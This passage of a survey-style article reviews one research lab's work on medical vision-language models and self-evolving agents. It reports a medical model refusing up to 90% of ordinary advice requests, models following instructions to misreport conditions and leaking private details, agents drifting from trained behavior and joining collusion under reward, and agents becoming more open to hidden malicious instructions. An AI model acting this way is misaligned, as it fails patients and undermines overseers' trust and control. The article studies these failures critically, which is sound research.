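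One way to judge the image score's contribution is to compare the new method with ordinary self-rewarding, in which the model picks the better of two answers. Ordinary self-rewarding cut the smaller model's rate to 24.0%, close to the new method's 21.0% after three rounds. The difference was larger for the bigger model, at 37.0% with ordinary self-rewarding and 28.0% with the new method. Changing $\lambda$ gives more direct evidence, as the smaller model's rate was 40.8% at 0.1, 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9. Using the image score alone gave a poor overall average of 67.5, so the model's own score was useful too.

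Later work has built on the idea with other training methods. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) places it in a line of reinforcement learning research that bases the reward on a model's own confidence or its checks of its own solutions.

### Testing medical models

A vision-language model that reports a nonexistent tumor can do much more harm than one that reports a nonexistent fork. *CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models were trustworthy enough for medicine. Its benchmark has about 18,000 images and 41,000 question-answer pairs, drawn from seven existing datasets. It covers 16 types of image, such as X-rays and microscope slides, and 27 parts of the body.

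They tested four medical models (LLaVA-Med, Med-Flamingo, MedVInT and RadFM) and two general ones (LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat) on five dimensions. They tested robustness only on the medical models, whose training data were known.

| Dimension | Test | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trustfulness | Answer questions about images, then say whether the answer is surely right | Accuracy was below 50% on most datasets. The medical models were wrong but confident in 38% to 59% of cases |
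| Fairness | Compare accuracy by age, sex and race | Models did best for patients aged 40 to 60 and worse for the elderly. Most did better for Hispanic or Caucasian patients |
| Safety | Resist instructions to hide or exaggerate a condition, or to give wrong treatment advice | All six models became less accurate. Only LLaVA-Med refused often, in 30% of cases |
| Privacy | Refuse to give a patient's marital status or social security number | The medical models refused less than 3% of the time, and the general ones 10% to 14% |
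| Robustness | Handle noisy images, or a type of image absent from training | Noise cut accuracy by up to 19 points, and models seldom declined to answer |

LLaVA-Med was so cautious that it refused up to 90% of ordinary requests for medical advice. Models mostly invented the private details they gave, but they also repeated private information that the researchers had put in the prompt. Qwen-VL-Chat was confidently wrong in only 17% of cases, far less often than any medical model, so specialized medical training had not taught those models to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

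GPT-4 wrote many of the open-ended questions from medical reports and also graded the answers, so its errors could affect the scores. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and several have only about seven billion parameters, so the failure rates do not describe current systems.

### Looking things up before answering

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model relevant documents to use when it answers. For a chest X-ray, these might be doctors' reports on similar X-rays. In *MMed-RAG*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this method to reduce factual errors in medical models, and found that it also caused new ones.

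In one test on eye images, they replaced the correct image with a noisy, unrelated one, and the model answered wrongly. When they added reports retrieved for the original image, 55.1% of those answers became correct, so the model was copying from the reports without using the image. In another test, 43.3% of the answers that the model had gotten right on its own became wrong once they added the reports.

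MMed-RAG has three parts. The first uses a classifier to identify the kind of image, such as an X-ray or a microscope slide, and sends it to a search system trained on that kind. The second ranks the retrieved reports by their similarity to the image, $S_1, S_2, \ldots$, and keeps those up to the first point where $\log(S_i/S_{i+1})$ exceeds a set threshold. With similarities of 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.50 and a threshold of 0.3, it would keep the first three reports, because $\log(0.77/0.50) \approx 0.43$.

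The third part is preference optimization, with pairs that target the errors above. To discourage copying, training makes the correct answer more likely with the real image and less likely with an unrelated, noisy one. If the model answered correctly only with the reports, training favors that answer over the wrong one it gave without them. If the reports led the model to a wrong answer, training favors the correct one it gave without them. After this training, the copying rate fell from 55.1% to 28.2%, and the rate at which reports turned correct answers into wrong ones fell from 43.3% to 8.4%.

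Xia and colleagues started from LLaVA-Med-1.5 and tested it on yes/no questions. In the table, greedy decoding means the model always writes its most probable next token. RULE is an earlier retrieval method from Yao's group.

| Dataset | Original model | Greedy decoding | RULE | MMed-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray (chest X-rays) | 75.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 75.8% | 78.3% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
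| Harvard-FairVLMed (eye images) | 63.0% | 82.5% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Quilt-1M (tissue slides) | 62.8% | 64.7% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| PMC-OA (tissue slides) | 59.3% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 64.5% |

MMed-RAG improved on the original model on every dataset, but greedy decoding alone gave most of the gain on eye images. Its advantage over RULE was clearest on tissue slides, and it did slightly worse than RULE on one set of X-rays. Accuracy of 64.5% on the last dataset is still low for yes/no questions.

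The paper's abstract reports a 43.8% improvement in factual accuracy, which is the average of two relative gains, 18.5% on answering questions and 69.1% on writing medical reports. The second gain is based on how closely the wording matches a reference report, an imperfect measure of factual accuracy because a report can share many words with the reference and still get the diagnosis wrong. Yao's group continued this work with MMedPO, a preference-optimization method for medical models published at ICML in 2025.

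### Honors

In 2024 Yao was a speaker in AAAI's *New Faculty Highlights* and shared the best paper award at KDD, as well as the TMLR award for the earlier Stanford project. The KDD paper, *CAT* (2024), introduced concept-based Taylor additive models, which explain a neural network's predictions through broad concepts such as a patient's family history or diet. William & Mary's announcement of the award names its doctoral student Viet Duong as lead author and Huajie Shao as Duong's adviser. Yao was the seventh of eight authors. A Cisco Faculty Research Award helped fund CARES and the work on self-rewarding, according to both papers' acknowledgments. For 2024, Yao's homepage also lists a National AI Research Resource Pilot Award, Creativity Hubs seed funding and an NC TraCS Pilot Award. For 2025 it lists an Amazon Research Award, a UNC Junior Faculty Development Award, a PharmAlliance Early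 Career Researcher Award and a Distinguished Vision Award from KDD's Health Day.

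## Agents that keep learning, and Yao's published views on safety (late 2025 to December 2026)

An *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools or software, to reach a goal. From late 2025, much of the Yao lab's work was on *self-evolving agents*, which change their own weights, memory or written skills from experience. Most of Yao's earlier models stopped learning once they were in use. By April 2026, Yao's homepage described the aim as building "generalizable and adaptive agentic foundation models", with uses in medicine, education and robotics. The first research direction it listed was helping agents keep adapting to unfamiliar environments and tasks.

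### Agent0: practice without human data

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This usually requires problems with known answers, which people have to write or check. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, tried to do without such problems. They made two copies of one model. One copy, the curriculum agent, writes problems, and the other, the executor, solves them using a tool that runs Python code. The two take turns being trained.

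The curriculum agent earns most for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The executor answers each problem ten times, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The main part of the reward is:

$$R_{\text{unc}} = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

If five of the ten answers agree, the reward is 1. If nine agree, it is 0.2, and if all ten agree, it is 0. A second part, $R_{\text{tool}}$, is a bonus for each time the executor runs code, up to four times. A penalty, $R_{\text{rep}}$, discourages problems that resemble others in the same batch. The total is:

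$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \max(0,\ \lambda_{\text{unc}} R_{\text{unc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} - R_{\text{rep}})$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ checks that the problem has the required form, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights.

The executor then practices on problems where its answers agree moderately often. There is no answer key, so its most common answer counts as correct. If six of ten answers agree, training makes those six more likely and the other four less likely. This reinforces an error whenever the most common answer is wrong, so the researchers made smaller updates where agreement was low. On those problems they also let unlikely words gain probability faster, because the correct reasoning may be something the model rarely writes.

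They tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. All scores below are percentages.

| Test | 4B model | 4B with tool | 4B Agent0 | 8B model | 8B with tool | 8B Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.7 | 46.3 | 60.6 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Minerva | 38.2 | 39.6 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 61.3 |
| MATH | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 88.6 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 94.5 |
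| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 24.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 28.0 |
| **Mathematics average** | 42.6 | 44.2 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 20.9 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.4 | 42.9 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 63.4 |
| BBEH | 7.6 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 |
| **General average** | 22.0 | 25.7 | 32.6 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 36.7 |

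The abstract reports improvements of 18% in mathematics and 24% in general reasoning. These are relative gains for the 8B model, equal to 9.0 and 7.1 percentage points. Access to the code tool, without any training, accounts for 4.0 of the 8B model's 9.0 points in mathematics and 1.6 of the 4B model's 9.9. The best competing method on the 8B model, Socratic-Zero, averaged 56.1% in mathematics with help from outside models.

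The choice of problems was critical. When the researchers left the curriculum agent untrained, the 8B model's mathematics average ended at 46.8%, lower than before any practice. Removing the tool bonus or the repetition penalty also left the average below its starting level. With all parts in place, it rose over three rounds from 55.1% to 56.5% and then 58.2%. The researchers reported no further rounds, so it is unclear how long such practice keeps helping. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement.

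### SkillRL: lessons in words

Agent0 stores what it learns in the model's weights. In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a library of written skills, short rules that the agent reads before it acts. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, turned the agent's successes and failures into skills and wrote demonstrations of how to use them. The agent first trained on these demonstrations. During the reinforcement learning that followed, o3 added skills for the kinds of task where the agent kept failing, and the library grew from 55 skills to 100.

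The agent, a 7B model, succeeded on 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for reinforcement learning without skills. On WebShop the success rates were 72.7% and 66.1%. Giving the agent raw records of past attempts instead of skills cut its ALFWorld score to 61.7%, which supports condensing experience into rules.

The researchers credited the skills with the whole 12.3-point gain on ALFWorld. But their system reached only 65.2% without o3's demonstrations, and the plain method it beat had no such demonstrations. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of skills from that of a stronger teacher. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey that covers SkillRL, raises a similar doubt about the whole line of work, because rewards for finished tasks don't show whether the skills or the model improved. However, a 3B version of SkillRL rerun for *SKILL0* (2026), with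 no demonstrations and no new skills during training, still scored 82.4% on ALFWorld.

SkillRL was runner-up for the best paper award at ICLR's 2026 MemAgents workshop. Yao also received a second Cisco Faculty Research Award that year.

### MetaClaw: meta-learning returns

While SkillRL trained an agent before use, *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns while a person is using it. The system works with OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, and has a fast and a slow way of learning.

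The fast way is to write skills. When the agent has failed several times, another language model reads the records and writes new rules, which take effect immediately. In one test, the agent lost credit on day 2 for changing a file without backing it up. The resulting rule to back up files first led it to handle a different file correctly on day 19.

The slow way is to train the weights by reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring the agent's steps. Switching to new weights briefly interrupts service, so MetaClaw trains only when the user seems to be away. This can be during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar.

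MetaClaw borrows the division between support and query sets from MAML, the meta-learning method on which Yao's doctoral work built. Failures that lead to new skills serve as the support set, and the agent's later attempts serve as the query set. Only the later attempts can train the weights, because training on the earlier failures would penalize the model for mistakes that a new skill had already fixed. The resemblance to MAML is partial, because MAML's update accounts for how a change in the starting weights will alter the adapted model, while MetaClaw's treats the written skills as given.

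The researchers wrote 934 test questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Some are multiple-choice, and others require changes to files. Part I has long, interdependent file tasks, and Part II has more tasks that depend on following set rules. "Files correct" means a file passed every automatic check.

| Model | Part I accuracy | Part I files correct | Part II accuracy | Part II files correct |
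|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Skills helped both models, especially the weaker one. They did not help Kimi-K2.5 finish more of the harder file tasks in Part I, but training its weights did. That training slightly lowered its multiple-choice score, as the model shifted towards working on files. All versions did similarly badly in the last days of Part I, when the tasks were hardest. The researchers cautioned that gains on their simulated workdays may not carry over to real use.

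They also added skills to AutoResearchClaw, the lab's system for turning a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. The share of stages that had to be repeated fell from 10.5% to 7.9%, and a combined robustness score rose from 0.714 to 0.845. These figures measure how smoothly the system ran, not the quality of the research.

### Other tests of self-evolution

MetaClaw's gains were smaller in *ClawArena* (2026), a benchmark that compared four models with and without it. MetaClaw raised the benchmark's CRS score by 0.33 to 1.19 points. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained 0.61 points from a base of 68.28. With MetaClaw, the agents failed less erratically but did not give more correct answers overall.

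Results for other self-evolving systems are also mixed. *Evo-Harness* (2026) reports scores for six earlier methods on Claude Opus 4.6. Only one of the six improved on the unaided model in all five tests, and several made it worse. The paper's own method gained 3.3 to 10.1 points. *EvoClawBench* (2026) found that the skills that agents write for themselves do not consistently raise scores.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, studied distribution shift, the main subject of Yao's Stanford years. They used simulated trading tasks to test eight methods that store memories or skills. Six beat an agent that did not learn when the new tasks were similar to the practice ones. Only four did when the researchers also changed how the market appeared or which opponents the agent faced. No method reliably replaced a learned rule after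 the market changed. Neither this comparison nor the one in *Evo-Harness* included Yao's systems.

In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), including Yao's collaborator Mohit Bansal, found that adding skills to an agent's library cut its performance on tasks from earlier stages by 13.8%, even though the skills those tasks needed were still there. MetaClaw's library only grows, although the agent sees just the most relevant skills for each task.

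### Learning that undoes alignment

A month before Agent0, Yao's lab published a warning about self-evolving agents. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argued that an agent trained to behave as its developers intend, which is called *alignment*, can stop doing so after release by learning from what brings it rewards. A single agent may discover that breaking a rule brings rewards, or a group may copy members that break it successfully. Yao was the last of 12 authors and one of two corresponding authors.

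The weights stayed fixed in all the experiments. The agents learned only from a record of earlier choices and rewards, which the researchers put in the prompt.

The single-agent test used mathematics problems. It deducted 0.7 units when the agent ran code and 0.2 when it reasoned without code. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, it nets 1.0 units without code and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, it nets more on average by running code if that raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

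The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code, one by direct preference optimization (DPO) and the other by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then gave each model 157 hard problems, with up to five easy problems before each one.

| Model | Used code, no easy problems | Used code, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems | Accuracy, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
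| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

A few easy problems were enough to reverse the training's effect on code use. The fall took several steps, so it looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden tipping point. The two trained versions also ended up less accurate than the original model, though only by two and eight problems out of 157.

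It is less clear that this was a failure of alignment. The agents were prompted to maximize reward and to draw lessons from experience. In the paper's sample prompt, a correct answer to a hard problem earns only 1.2 units. If the agents saw that figure, code would have to raise their chance of success by about 42 percentage points to offset the reward lost by using it, and skipping it could be the right choice.

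The next test was a game for eight copies of Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, every agent decided whether to join an action the researchers called collusion. If enough agents joined, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, those who had joined lost 20% and the rest lost nothing. The researchers had trained some versions not to join.

When success required four agents, training at first lowered the share who joined from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. The share then rose as agents saw the joint action succeed. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight agents, early failures usually lowered the share, often almost to zero. The number of agents required mattered more than the size of the reward.

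This shows that the example of others can override a trained preference. It is weaker evidence about wrongdoing, because the sample prompt describes the joint action as investing in a shared pool. The prompt doesn't present this as forbidden, and everyone gains if it succeeds.

The last test was a negotiation. Eight agents formed two sides, such as nightclub owners who wanted a higher noise limit and residents who wanted a lower one. Over six rounds they proposed limits and scored each other's proposals. A proposal counted as a violation if it did not move the limit in the direction the agent's own side wanted. Violations were most common when one side had a single member. They increased over the rounds for Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low for the version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO. The DPO result is contrary to the paper's general conclusion that alignment training gives limited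 protection. The definition of a violation is strict, since it includes offering a compromise or merely accepting the current limit.

The experiments were short, and none of the models was among the strongest even in 2025. Deleting the record would have restored the models' original behavior, because the weights never changed.

### What this means for the lab's own agents

MetaClaw lacks that simple remedy because its rules stay in the library and its training changes the weights. If skipping a precaution improved the agent's scores, the habit could outlast the experience that produced it. The effect depends on what the reward favors, and it can also be good, as with the rule about backups. Agent0's tool bonus likewise worked against the drift seen in the mathematics test. Over three rounds, the average number of times the executor ran code rose from 1.65 to 2.60 per problem.

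The lab's later papers barely address the warning. The Agent0 paper cites it only to support a different point, that self-training systems are limited by the model's existing knowledge. Its ethics statement does recommend that future users monitor such agents, and all code in the experiments ran in an isolated environment. The SkillRL and MetaClaw papers do not cite the warning, and their experiments measure task success but not whether the effects of alignment training last.

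Other research suggests that the gap matters. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), whose experiments included MetaClaw, reported that self-evolution made personal agents more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), which covers MetaClaw, found that benchmarks still report too little about how skill libraries change and what safety problems these libraries bring.

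### Joint positions and Yao's own

Yao's broadest publication on safety is *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 40 researchers. It uses "reliable" for how well a model performs and "responsible" for how well its behavior fits ethical principles and social values. Xinyu Yang of Carnegie Mellon led the project. Yao is the last author and one of those listed in an "advisory role", so the survey's positions are not Yao's alone.

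The survey covers nine areas: bias and fairness, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. The remedies it reviews include several that Yao had worked on, such as preference training, retrieval, asking models to state their confidence, and creating extra training examples to prepare for distribution shift. Its open problems include the fairness of tools that detect AI-written text, the robustness of watermarks, and how language models store knowledge.

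Because some areas interact, it also pairs security with privacy and uncertainty with alignment, and discusses hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift and alignment as a group. For example, a model given unfamiliar data may confidently produce a made-up answer.

The survey deals with models used as their developers intend and excludes deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. It covers research up to May 2025, before the lab's papers on self-evolving agents.

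Yao's homepage lists alignment as one aim of the lab's work on training agents. Neither the homepage nor the lab's papers on self-evolving agents contain a personal statement by Yao on catastrophic risk, AI regulation or the pace of AI development.
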